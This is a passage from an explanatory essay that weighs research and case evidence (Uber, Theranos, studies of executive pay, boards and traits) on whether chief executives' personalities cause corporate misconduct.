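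The effects of past conduct, values and politics are not clearly larger than those of personality. Yost and Yu found a difference of 5.3 percentage points on an average of 15.7%. That is about a third, almost exactly the proportion Banerjee and colleagues found when they linked overconfidence to shareholder lawsuits. The studies of legal records and values report much bigger differences, but each covers only about 220 companies, while Yost and Yu had 65,044 yearly observations. Part of the gap may be real, because fraud by a few people could depend more on character than a safety violation does, but I would still expect the larger figures to shrink in a bigger sample.

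Few of these results have independent confirmation. Yost and Yu cite the objection that studies of executives' private behavior tend to use small, hand-collected samples, such as people with pilot's licenses or accounts on a website for extramarital affairs. The follow-up to Davidson and colleagues' findings comes from the same group. Dey (2022), in *When Hiring CEOs, Focus on Character*, describes further work linking minor legal records and heavy personal spending to insider trading and risky business activity. The closest to independent confirmation is the evidence on backdated stock options, which one team linked to accounting fraud and Yost and Yu linked to violations before 2002.

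Each measure of an executive's past conduct or background usually comes from one team, so other researchers have had little chance to dispute the findings. Many more teams have studied narcissism, and they often disagree because they measure it differently. Researchers studying background can also choose from a huge number of facts about an executive's life. Rau, for example, has studied chief executives who lived through disasters in childhood and, separately, those whose mothers lived near hazardous waste. If researchers tested 20 facts that had no effect, they should expect about one to pass the usual test of significance, and that one would be the easiest to publish.

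### Using a leader's stated worldview

Outsiders usually know more about a leader's worldview than about the leader's driving record, because leaders talk about their views. If strong partisanship predicts anything, it predicts more misconduct, whichever side the leader is on. The politics study therefore gives no reason to trust a company more because its chief executive shares one's politics.

The values study seems more encouraging, because chief executives who talked more about trust and duty had less fraud. But the two studies treat moral language in opposite ways. Pichler and colleagues count "moral" as a sign of concern for others, while Fewer and Tarakci count "noble" and "righteous" as signs of self-importance. Most listeners would struggle to tell apart a chief executive who often says the company has a moral duty to the public and one who calls its mission noble, but the first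 would look safer in one study and the second more dangerous in the other.

Words are also easier to fake than a history of honest tax returns. The word counts in the values study covered three years of letters, calls and interviews, and the chief executives had no idea that anyone would count their words. A single speech or published statement of principles is much weaker evidence, especially from someone who knows that outsiders will judge the company by it.

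Concern for others could even lead a chief executive to break a rule, for example by falsifying the accounts to save employees' jobs. Pichler and colleagues checked for this by testing whether self-transcending values were less protective at companies close to bankruptcy. They found no sign of it, though a sample of 224 companies can't rule it out.

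## What do Uber and Theranos show?

Outsiders who want to judge a chief executive usually compare the person with someone known for a corporate scandal, such as Travis Kalanick of Uber or Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos. They rarely search court records or count words in conference calls. Courts and regulators have examined both companies closely, so we know far more about how the rule-breaking happened there than we could learn from a dataset.

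### Uber and the transport authorities

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with an app for ordering limousines. That October, the city's transport agency and the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop operating. It removed "Cab" from its name and kept operating. It later added rides with ordinary people who drove their own cars, most of them without a taxi license.

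Uber did much the same in many other cities. It launched without permission, and by the time officials acted, it had thousands of riders and drivers who could press politicians to change the rules. When inspectors ticketed drivers or impounded their cars, Uber generally paid. Suppose 500 drivers in a city each bring in $200 a week for the company, and inspectors catch ten of them a week at a cost of $2,000 each. The company pays $20,000 a week to keep $100,000, so the penalties give it no reason to stop, though it would save money by making its drivers harder to catch.

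In March 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to evade inspectors. Staff looked for accounts that probably belonged to inspectors, such as those of people who kept opening the app near a government office or paid with a card from a police credit union. The app then showed those people imaginary cars, or none, and drivers canceled on them. Portland, Oregon, where Uber had launched without permission in December 2014, later found that the company had tagged the accounts of 16 officials and refused 29 of their ride requests. The newspaper reported that Uber's lawyers had approved the program. Uber first defended Greyball as protection against people who broke its terms of service, but within a week said it would stop using the tool against regulators.

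The evidence for attributing all this to Kalanick is mixed. He was a co-founder, but he became chief executive only in December 2010, after the first order to stop. Uber's rivals Lyft and Sidecar offered rides with unlicensed drivers before Uber did, and California's regulator fined all three companies $20,000 each in 2012. In April 2013 Kalanick published a paper complaining that competitors were gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules, and announced that Uber would do the same wherever regulators tolerated it. Since companies with different leaders made the same choice in the same market, competition probably explains a good part of that choice. Competition is a weaker explanation for Greyball, since no similar tool has come to light at Lyft or Sidecar.

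### The breach that Uber hid

The facts of Uber's 2016 data breach are better established, because the company admitted them in a 2022 *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors promised not to charge Uber in return for its cooperation.

In September 2014 Uber learned that an outsider had used a security key, which an employee had accidentally published online, to open an unencrypted file with the names and license numbers of about 50,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission, which oversees consumer privacy in the US, began asking about Uber's data security. In April 2015 Uber hired its first chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, who had spent years as a prosecutor in the office that would later charge him.

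On November 4, 2016, Sullivan testified to the Commission about the first breach and Uber's storage of data. Ten days later he received an email from someone who claimed to have copied Uber's database. Two hackers had taken about 57 million user records, including 600,000 drivers' license numbers.

The security team closed the hole within hours, and Sullivan told his staff to tightly control knowledge of the breach. The hackers wanted a six-figure sum, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The program's rules let people publicize a flaw once Uber had fixed it, and described copying user data as "not cool". Sullivan had the hackers sign agreements that forbade them to reveal the breach and falsely stated that they had taken no data.

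In December 2016 Uber's lawyers told the Commission that the company had encrypted all new backup files since August 2014. The stolen file was newer than that and unencrypted. The lawyers didn't know about the breach, and Sullivan, who had received their answers in draft, didn't correct them. In April 2017 he approved a letter asking the Commission to close its investigation. The people who wrote to the Commission were honest, but they gave it false information because one executive controlled what they knew.

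A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of misprision, or concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to the Justice Department. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear his petition in its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

The agreed facts leave out how much Kalanick knew. The 2020 criminal complaint against Sullivan quotes messages the two men exchanged soon after the hackers' email. Kalanick wanted to know exactly what the hacker had, and wrote that the company could be flexible about money if it could treat the matter as a bug bounty. The messages suggest that he knew about the payment, but not that he knew anyone was misleading the Commission. Prosecutors never charged him.

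Uber reported its 2014 breach to the affected drivers, the Commission and state authorities, although it took about five months to do so and paid New York a $20,000 penalty for the delay. It hid the next breach under the same chief executive. A theory based only on the chief executive's traits would predict the same conduct both times, since Kalanick's personality is unlikely to have changed much in two years. But by November 2016 the Commission was already investigating, the security chief had just testified, a second breach would have made the first look much worse, and a new person was in charge of the response.

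### The 2017 investigation

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of her year at the company. She wrote that her manager had propositioned her on her first day on his team, and that the personnel department had declined to punish him because he performed well. Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his colleague Tammy Albarrán led the inquiry, which included interviews with more than 200 people. A second law firm reviewed 215 complaints of harassment, discrimination, bullying and other misconduct, and Uber fired 20 employees.

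Uber published Covington's recommendations in June 2017 but not its findings. Covington's first recommendation was to review Kalanick's responsibilities and give some of them to others. It also recommended an independent chair of the board, stronger internal controls, better training for managers, and the removal of company values that employees had used to excuse bad behavior, such as "Always Be Hustlin'". The investigators seem to have treated the chief executive as one problem among several, but outsiders can't tell how much weight they gave him without seeing the findings.

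Kalanick went on leave. A week later five large investors demanded his resignation, and he agreed, though he kept a seat on the board. In August 2017 Uber replaced him with Dara Khosrowshahi, who had run the travel company Expedia.

### Uber before and after

If the chief executive's character was the main cause of Uber's conduct, a new chief executive should have improved it. The handling of the 2016 breach fits that prediction. In September 2017 Sullivan sent Khosrowshahi a summary that did not mention that the hackers had obtained the data. Uber investigated further, and on November 21 it disclosed the breach and fired Sullivan and another person who had led the response. It also hired a chief legal officer, a chief ethics and compliance officer, a chief trust and security officer and its first chief privacy officer. In the 2022 agreement the prosecutors credited the new leadership with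 a "strong tone from the top".

But a new chief executive has good reasons to reveal a predecessor's misconduct, because the blame falls on someone else and hiding it would make the newcomer responsible too. Revealing one's own misconduct is harder. The board may also deserve some credit, since Bloomberg reported in 2017 that an outside law firm had discovered the breach while examining Sullivan's team for the directors.

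The crash of a self-driving Uber reflects worse on the new leadership. On March 18, 2018, seven months after Khosrowshahi's appointment, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) summarizes the main findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the manufacturer's automatic braking. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone.

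The NTSB determined that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. It named three contributing failures at Uber's self-driving unit: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against operators' tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does most of the driving. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

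The crash is hard to attribute to one chief executive. Uber set up the unit in 2015, under Kalanick. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the required state permit, and moved them to Arizona after California revoked their registrations. So the crash happened in a state with lax rules partly because of a decision made under Kalanick. But in the autumn of 2017, after Khosrowshahi had arrived, the unit reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator could have watched the road and noticed that the first was watching a show. A dataset that assigns violations to the chief executive in office at the time would count the crash against Khosrowshahi alone.

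NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that "safety starts at the top," according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. He may be right, but a company of Uber's size has several levels of leadership, including the head of the self-driving unit. Robbie Miller, a manager in that unit, warned colleagues by email about unsafe testing five days before the crash, according to a report in The Information. If the warning never left the unit, even a chief executive who wanted to hear bad news would not have heard it.

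After the crash, Uber suspended testing, went back to two operators and began building a formal system for managing safety risks. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes Sumwalt on the ineffective safety culture "that existed at the time", which suggests he thought it had improved. If so, it improved under the chief executive who was already in office during the crash, so the death and the investigation probably did more to improve it than the earlier change of leader.

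Uber's relations with transport authorities also stayed difficult. London's transport authority refused to renew its license in September 2017, mostly over conduct that predated Khosrowshahi, and a court granted a short license the next year. The authority refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had been able to upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips in late 2018 and early 2019. A court restored the license in 2020. The fault in the accounts looks like carelessness, whereas Greyball was a deliberate attempt to deceive officials, so Uber may have become less dishonest without fully complying with the rules.

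Several other things changed at around the same time as the chief executive, and most of them could have improved Uber's conduct under anyone:

| Change | When | How it could affect conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states legalized ride-hailing | Mainly 2013–2017 | Left fewer rules to evade |
| Uber stopped using Greyball against regulators | March 2017, under Kalanick | Followed exposure in the press |
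| Directors accepted Covington's recommendations | June 2017 | Added controls and a more independent board |
| Investors removed founders' extra votes | January 2018 | Made a chief executive easier to dismiss |
| Uber paid US states $148 million over the breach | September 2018 | Brought ten years of outside security checks |
| Uber accepted a stricter Federal Trade Commission order | October 2018 | Brought 20 years of outside privacy checks |
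| Uber sold shares to the public | May 2019 | Required published accounts |

The new leader may have caused some of these changes, since a more combative chief executive might have fought the Commission or refused to share power. The new leader clearly didn't cause others, such as legalization. Uber's history alone isn't enough to separate the leader's effect from other causes. Comparing Uber with Lyft, which kept the same chief executive during these years, would help a little. If Lyft's dealings with regulators improved just as much, the change of leader at Uber probably mattered less than it appears. Studies of many leadership changes provide a much better test.

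### What Theranos claimed

Theranos, by contrast, had its founder in charge from the start until shortly before it closed. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, at 19, to make blood testing cheaper and less painful. From 2013 the pharmacy chain Walgreens offered Theranos's tests to the public, and investors eventually valued the company at $9 billion.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's civil complaint of March 2018 describes what Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, told investors between late 2013 and 2015, while the company raised more than $700 million. They said that its portable analyzer could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Theranos used its own analyzer for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it sold and ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified to accept small samples. Holmes also told investors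 that the US military had used the technology in Afghanistan, which it had not. She said the company expected more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it earned a little more than $100,000.

Some of these claims might have begun as optimism about a technology still in development, as in the cases Schrand and Zechman describe. Others are hard to explain that way because they concerned facts Holmes would have known, such as who wrote a report. At her trial, she admitted that she had added the logos of drug companies, including Pfizer, to reports that Theranos had written itself and sent to Walgreens. She said she regretted it and had wanted to show that the companies had worked with Theranos.

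### Who knew about the problems

Several employees told Theranos's leaders about the problems. Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory, testified that he warned Holmes and Balwani before the 2013 public launch that the tests were not ready. He resigned the next year. Tyler Shultz, a young researcher, emailed Holmes in April 2014 about failed quality checks and misleading data, and received a scornful reply from Balwani. He left and told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the board, but his grandfather did not believe him. Erika Cheung, another laboratory worker, also raised concerns and left.

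Shultz and Cheung then went to outsiders. Shultz wrote to New York State's health department under a false name, and Cheung wrote to the federal agency that supervises laboratories in September 2015. Both spoke to John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, whose first article on Theranos appeared that October. Theranos's lawyers pursued Shultz, whose parents spent more than $400,000 on his defense. In January 2016 federal inspectors reported that problems at the company's California laboratory put patients' health and safety in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own analyzer, and the government banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

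Inspectors could have found out earlier, but according to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), during a state inspection in late 2013 Balwani told employees not to enter or leave the room that held Theranos's own machines. The inspector saw the laboratory with ordinary commercial equipment. Like Uber, which used software to keep inspectors from seeing its cars, Theranos controlled what officials saw when they thought they were checking the company.

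Theranos's directors included two former secretaries of state (George Shultz and Henry Kissinger), a former secretary of defense and two former senators, but few of them knew anything about laboratory testing. Even a more expert board would have struggled to overrule Holmes, because a new class of shares with 100 votes each gave her more than 99% of the votes. Carreyrou quotes Shultz's testimony that the board never voted because there was no point.

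The board had more power earlier. According to Carreyrou, the directors decided in 2008 to replace Holmes as chief executive after employees told them that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. She talked them out of it in a single meeting. Holmes had also dismissed the finance chief in 2006 after he questioned the honesty of the company's demonstrations, and Theranos went without one for years. Kutter and Weiß found that finance chiefs account for more of the differences in misreporting than chief executives do, but Theranos had nobody in that job who could have refused to go along.

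### The verdicts

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani in June 2018, and Theranos closed that September. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. In July 2022 another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts he faced, including those concerning patients.

The two trials covered largely the same events. Holmes testified that Balwani, with whom she had lived, had abused and controlled her, which he denied. The juries also heard somewhat different evidence, so the different verdicts don't prove that Balwani was guiltier. The verdicts are a poor basis for data, because a researcher who recorded convictions would list fraud against patients for the deputy but not for the chief executive, although they had run the company together.

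Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 11¼ years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025. In March 2026 Davila reduced Holmes's sentence by a year under a new rule that allows shorter sentences for defendants who did not personally cause substantial financial hardship (Reason, *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year*, 2026). Holmes owed $452 million in restitution to 12 investors, but every investor in the rounds at issue had confirmed in writing that they could afford to lose everything, and prosecutors could not identify any who had suffered hardship.

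Holmes asked the president to commute her sentence (Voreacos, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*). By September, she was reportedly due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*). Balwani argued that prosecutors had failed to correct false testimony from investors, but the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in October 2026, so his conviction and sentence stand (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

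### Why famous scandals can't test a trait

Uber and Theranos are very weak evidence that bold, domineering founders are dangerous. Many people have drawn that conclusion from these cases, and it may be true.

Suppose 90% of founders who raise more than $500 million are unusually self-confident, because timid people seldom ask for so much money. About 90% of the frauds at such companies would then happen under self-confident founders even if confidence made no difference. To find out whether it matters, we need to know how common such confidence is among founders whose companies committed no fraud, and a list of scandals leaves them out. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by also checking the legal records of chief executives at similar companies with no fraud case.

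Famous frauds aren't typical of frauds in general. Imagine 1,000 start-ups, 200 with bold founders and 800 with quiet ones, and suppose 2% of each group commit fraud. That gives 4 frauds under bold founders and 16 under quiet ones. Journalists and film-makers prefer a vivid main character, so perhaps 3 of the 4 become famous, compared with 1 of the 16. Three of the four famous frauds then involve bold founders, although the fraud rate was the same in both groups. The other 196 companies with bold founders committed no fraud, but hardly anyone will cite them as evidence about boldness.

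The outcome also changes how people describe the leader. In *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, Staw (1975) asked small groups of students to estimate a company's future sales and earnings from its accounts, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Students who were told that their group had done well described it as more cohesive and more open to new ideas than students who were told that theirs had done badly.

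The same thing seems to have happened to Holmes. In 2014 Fortune put her on its cover, and writers often compared her with Steve Jobs. Her secrecy looked like sensible protection of an invention, and her refusal to accept doubts looked like determination. After 2015 the same habits looked like signs of fraud. Anyone who rates Holmes's personality today already knows what happened to Theranos, so we would learn little from a high score for narcissism or overconfidence.

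We can't separate the leader's character from the leader's power in the Uber and Theranos cases either. Both were private companies with founders who had extra votes, investors who competed for shares, and few outsiders able to check their claims. Control would matter more if a bold founder with little control behaved well and a cautious one with complete control behaved badly, but neither company had such a founder. Dyck, Fang and colleagues' much larger study of start-ups doesn't settle the question because it measured control of the board but not personality.

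### What the cases are good for

A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Theranos disproves the idea that a board of eminent people will prevent fraud. Sullivan's case shows that an impressive record as a prosecutor doesn't guarantee that someone will be candid with a regulator.

Cases can also show how misconduct happened. A correlation between a chief executive's traits and misconduct doesn't show whether the leader gave an order, ignored a warning or appointed someone who did either. At Uber, investigators could trace the false statement about encryption from the draft in the security chief's inbox to the answers that the lawyers sent the Commission. That trail shows where to intervene to prevent a repeat. Lawyers who answer a regulator's questions need their own access to security records, so that they don't have to rely on an executive who has something to hide.

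Employees found the problems first at both companies, and internal complaints usually failed. Fowler's complaints to Uber's personnel department changed little until she published them. Shultz and Cheung got results only after they approached regulators and a journalist. Miller's warning about the self-driving cars stayed inside Uber and came too late to prevent Herzberg's death. These cases show that employees can have evidence of danger months or years before outsiders do. We can't tell from them how often internal complaints work, because a complaint that leads to a quiet fix seldom makes the news.

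Investors also had more power at Uber than at Theranos. The five investors who demanded Kalanick's resignation held about 40% of Uber's votes, according to The New York Times, and he left within a day. Theranos's investors had put in hundreds of millions of dollars but held less than 1% of the votes. They could sue, and some did, but they couldn't remove Holmes. The patients who received unreliable results had even less influence, since they had no shares, board seat or way to inspect the laboratory. Arizona's attorney general later recovered $4.65 million for about 176,000 Arizonans who had bought the tests, or roughly $26 each.

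## Is the chief executive the cause, or do boards, pay and pressure explain the pattern?

Uber got a new chief executive, stronger internal controls and outside security checks within little more than a year, so it is hard to say which of them changed its conduct. Researchers who compare hundreds of companies face the same problem. Companies tend to have worse records of misconduct when their leaders score high for narcissism or overconfidence, or seem to bend tax rules. But something else may explain both the leader and the record, such as the board that picked the leader, the way it pays, or the pressure on the company.

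### Boards hire the leader they want

A board that has decided to close plants and cut costs will probably look for a chief executive who has done so elsewhere and doesn't mind conflict. If accidents then rise, a researcher will find a real correlation between aggressive leaders and accidents. But the board decided to cut costs before it chose the leader, and accidents might have risen just as much under anyone willing to carry out that decision.

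*Does the Market Value CEO Styles?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) presents the extreme version of this argument. If every style of chief executive is in plentiful supply, a company can hire whichever style it wants, and the person adds nothing that the company didn't already intend. Leaders make a difference of their own only if some companies can't get the kind they would prefer, because certain skills are scarce or the job market works badly. Real hiring must lie somewhere in between, since boards make mistakes and good candidates sometimes turn them down.

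A board's choice of chief executive can help predict rule-breaking even if the leader's personality has no effect on it, because the choice shows what the board wants. But dismissing an aggressive leader may not help, because the same board would probably hire another.

Founders are a partial exception because no board appointed them, and they often picked their own directors. But investors chose to back them, and may have done so because the founders seemed bold.

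### Departures that nobody planned

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) separates the chief executive's influence from the board's plans by comparing two kinds of departure. Exogenous departures, such as those caused by death or illness, have little to do with company policy, and the same is roughly true of retirement at the normal age. The rest, such as dismissals, are endogenous. If policy depends on the chief executive's personal style, it should shift after both kinds, because a new person brings new habits. If it depends on what the board wants, it should shift mainly after endogenous departures.

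*Managers Who Lack Style* (2011) summarizes an earlier draft of a study by Fee and colleagues, which covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007. They found no significant evidence of unusual changes in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after exogenous departures. They called this quite surprising, since earlier researchers had credited managers with a substantial role in these policies. The published version also found that policies varied no more than normal after exogenous departures, but that they changed by abnormally large amounts after endogenous ones.

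Fee and colleagues found that the changes after endogenous departures were larger when the company probably had a deeper pool of candidates to choose from. They take this as a sign that leaders are not interchangeable, and that boards anticipate the effect of a candidate's style when they choose. If they are right, chief executives do cause changes, but predicting which companies will change means looking at what their boards want.

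Fee and colleagues also found that managers did not seem to carry their styles to new employers, which conflicts with Bertrand and Schoar's finding that a manager's record at one company predicts the record at the next. They also reject the F-test, which studies that follow managers between jobs usually use to check whether a set of labels (here, one for each manager) explains more variation than chance would. One likely reason is that company policies persist from year to year, which also causes problems for adjusted R-squared.

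Unplanned departures are limited evidence because a board that suddenly loses its chief executive may look for someone similar to keep things steady. Policy would then stay the same, even if a very different successor would have changed it. Fee and colleagues also studied business policies, not violations. Wernicke and colleagues found a sizable CEO effect on conduct ratings after unforced departures, but both results can be right, because a CEO effect includes any lasting change after a handover, while Fee and colleagues asked whether the change was bigger than usual.

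### Pay that rewards a volatile share price

Pay could lead to rule-breaking whatever the leader's personality. The holder of a stock option gains when the share price rises but can lose no more than the option itself when it falls, so bigger price swings make the option worth more. With a strike price of $100, an option pays $20 if the share ends at $120 and nothing if it ends at $80, or $10 on average if the two are equally likely. If the share is instead equally likely to end at $160 or $40, its average price is still $100, but the option pays $30 on average. Researchers call the sensitivity of an executive's wealth to the size of these swings vega, and its sensitivity to the share price itself delta.

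Skimping on safety is a gamble of this kind, because it saves money every year and costs a lot only if an inspection or accident exposes it. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, therefore tested whether companies have more workplace violations when their chief executives have higher vega. They used Violation Tracker records for 1,916 US listed companies from 2000 to 2018, which each averaged 0.41 violations a year. They compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for factors including size, cash flow, share returns and the chief executive's age and tenure.

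A one-standard-deviation increase in vega was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. Delta and cash pay made no significant difference. The percentages are rough because Chircop and colleagues used the same shortcut as Yost and Yu. A more direct conversion puts the increase in violations nearer 4%. That is about one extra violation per company every 50 years, which is tiny for any one company but adds up over thousands.

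The best evidence that pay is the cause comes from a change in accounting rules. Before 2005, US companies could disclose the cost of stock options in a note to the accounts instead of deducting it from reported profit. A new standard required them to deduct it, and boards then granted far fewer options. Chircop and colleagues compared the third of companies with the highest option costs to the third with the lowest, before the change (2002–2004) and after it (2006–2008). Workplace safety violations and penalties fell in the first group relative to the second. The standard was not meant to improve workplace safety, and it changed the pay of bold and timid executives alike.

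This isn't conclusive, because the later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which may have hit the two groups differently, although their violations had followed similar trends before the rule. The sample also leaves out mining, construction, agriculture, utilities and finance, so it misses some of the most dangerous workplaces.

Chircop and colleagues found signs of how this kind of pay might lead to violations. The link between vega and violations was stronger at companies that had cut certain overheads below what their sales would predict, at those that had laid off many workers, and at those with high output per employee. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of overheads includes much besides safety spending. Companies with more violations were also more profitable, which may explain why boards keep offering this kind of pay.

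The evidence linking risk-taking pay to false accounts is weaker. Earlier researchers had linked vega to misstatements, but Kutter could not reproduce that result, although he could reproduce most others in this literature. He also points to surveys in which executives say they manage earnings to raise the share price and reduce its swings, whereas someone with a high vega should want larger swings.

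Pay also complicates the research on overconfidence, because executives classified as overconfident by the option measure may also gain more from a volatile share price. Unless researchers separate overconfidence from this pay incentive, they could attribute some effects of pay to overconfidence.

### Targets and tight money

A company's circumstances can also push people toward breaking rules, whoever leads it. Chircop and colleagues cite Caskey and Ozel's finding that companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. This suggests that some companies reached their forecasts by cutting safety spending or overworking staff. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies that have trouble raising money invest too little in safety.

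Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that when managers from headquarters visit a site, misconduct there usually falls, but it rises if the company is under pressure. Perhaps the visitors usually talk about safety but switch to output when the company is having a bad year.

Chief executives help create the pressure on their companies, so pressure isn't entirely separate from character. Lee and colleagues found that founders are more likely than hired chief executives to publish profit forecasts that turn out too high. Staff then have to meet those forecasts. Even an analyst's target, which looks like outside pressure, may have started as the chief executive's own optimistic guess.

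Industries also differ, partly because some work is more hazardous and perhaps because norms vary. Uber, for example, copied rivals who were already using unlicensed drivers. Comparing a refinery's chief executive with a bank's would therefore teach us little about either person.

### People who owe the leader their jobs

The people around a chief executive can make fraud easier or harder. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to get caught, when more of their top executives and directors had got their jobs under the current chief executive. The chief executives of these companies were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fraud came to light. Ties from earlier jobs, universities or social clubs had no significant effect, so the risk seems to come more from people owing the chief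 executive their position than from personal acquaintance.

This result supports the idea that leaders influence a company through appointments, which can happen even without bad character. A modest, well-liked chief executive in their twelfth year will have appointed nearly everyone at the top. If the finance chief proposes hiding a loss, perhaps nobody in the room will feel free to object.

It also means that a dataset of detected fraud may make leaders with many loyal appointees look safer than they are.

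### Individuals, issues and organizations

Psychologists have asked a similar question about employees in general. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work and sorted the causes into the person making the choice (the apple), the issue itself (the case) and the organization (the barrel). A clerk might refuse to approve a faulty brake but agree to backdate an invoice by a day, because nobody seems to get hurt. The same clerk might refuse both at a company where the last person who backdated an invoice lost their job.

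When Kish-Gephart and colleagues modeled all three kinds of cause together, they found that each contributed to unethical choices, and they called for more studies that measure several kinds in the same people. Such studies were scarce. O'Boyle, Forsyth and O'Boyle (2011), in *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels*, note that research on harmful behavior at work has focused largely on individual traits and perceptions. If most researchers measure individuals, evidence for individual causes will accumulate whether or not the workplace matters more. Research on chief executives has a similar bias, since a dataset with a narcissism score and no measure of the company's culture can show an effect of narcissism but not of culture.

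Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that several of the causes predicted people's behavior better than their stated intentions. They suggest that some unethical choices are impulsive, made with little weighing of costs and benefits. If the same is true of managers, experiments like Pichler and colleagues', which asked managers whether they would consider misdating a sale, may understate the influence of values. But it would also mean that the sincere intentions of leaders and employees protect less against misconduct than they seem to.

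None of this measures chief executives directly. Most employees have a boss who can fire them and rules that someone else wrote, but a chief executive helps make the rules. Personality could therefore matter more at the top.

### How trait researchers try to rule out the alternatives

Many of the trait studies compare a company with itself before and after a change of leader, as Ham and colleagues did for finance chiefs and Yost and Yu did for tax-aggressive executives. This comparison can't separate the leader's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, and Fee and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious problem. They found unusual policy changes only after departures that the board may have influenced, and ordinary successions include many such departures.

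Other researchers, including Davidson and colleagues and Pichler and colleagues, use matched samples, pairing each fraud company with a similar one that had no fraud. They can pair companies only on recorded characteristics, such as size and industry, and nobody records how much a board wants a good profit this year. Even a long list of characteristics may not be enough. Chircop and colleagues paired companies on more than ten, and the leaders in their comparison group were still older and longer-serving than those in the group with higher vega.

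A better instrumental variable than the one Bai and colleagues used for founders would solve the problem. But one is hard to find, because most things that make a company likely to have a bold leader, such as its age, industry or investors, also affect how it behaves.

Davidson and colleagues compare the chief executive with the finance chief at the same company, which may be the cleverest attempt to separate the executive's influence from the company's. But the comparison doesn't show that the company would have avoided fraud without the executive who had a legal record, because someone else under the same pressure might have committed it instead.

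### Results that depend on the yardstick

A study can deal with all these problems and still give an answer that depends on small choices about measurement. In the third essay of his dissertation, Kutter examined research on whether executives' shares and options lead to worse financial reporting. Some studies had found that they do, some that they don't, and some had found the reverse. The studies measured company size, executives' incentives and bad reporting itself in very different ways, mostly without a theoretical reason for preferring one measure to another. The use of matched samples, which many people suspected was the explanation, seems to matter less, because studies that tried both matched and unmatched samples usually got similar results from each.

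Kutter then reran the analysis many times, changing one measure at a time. He tracked the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the usual gauge of how much chance could have moved the estimate). Researchers normally call a result significant if the t-statistic is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96.

| Measure changed | Average change in t-statistic | Largest change |
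|---|---|---|
| Company size | 0.55 | 4.97 |
| Pay incentives | 1.46 | 7.81 |
| Reporting outcome | 2.42 | 11.25 |

A result with a t-statistic of 2.5 would look solid in a journal, but swapping one reasonable measure of bad reporting for another could turn it into 0.1, which is almost no evidence, or 4.9, which is very strong evidence. Results with much larger t-statistics are less fragile, since a t-statistic of 10 would still be strong after falling by 2.42. But many findings in this field aren't far above the significance threshold. Chircop and colleagues' main t-statistics were 2.04 for the number of violations and 1.69 for penalties. Their result survived several changes of method, which counts in its favor, though all of these tests relied on the same enforcement records.

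Kutter studied pay and accounting, not personality. Findings about traits are probably at least as sensitive to research choices, because researchers must choose among measures of narcissism that often disagree, and then among accruals, corrected accounts, enforcement releases and lawsuits as signs of misconduct. When one study links narcissism to fraud and another doesn't, the difference may come more from these choices than from the executives.

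### When a trait matters only under weak oversight

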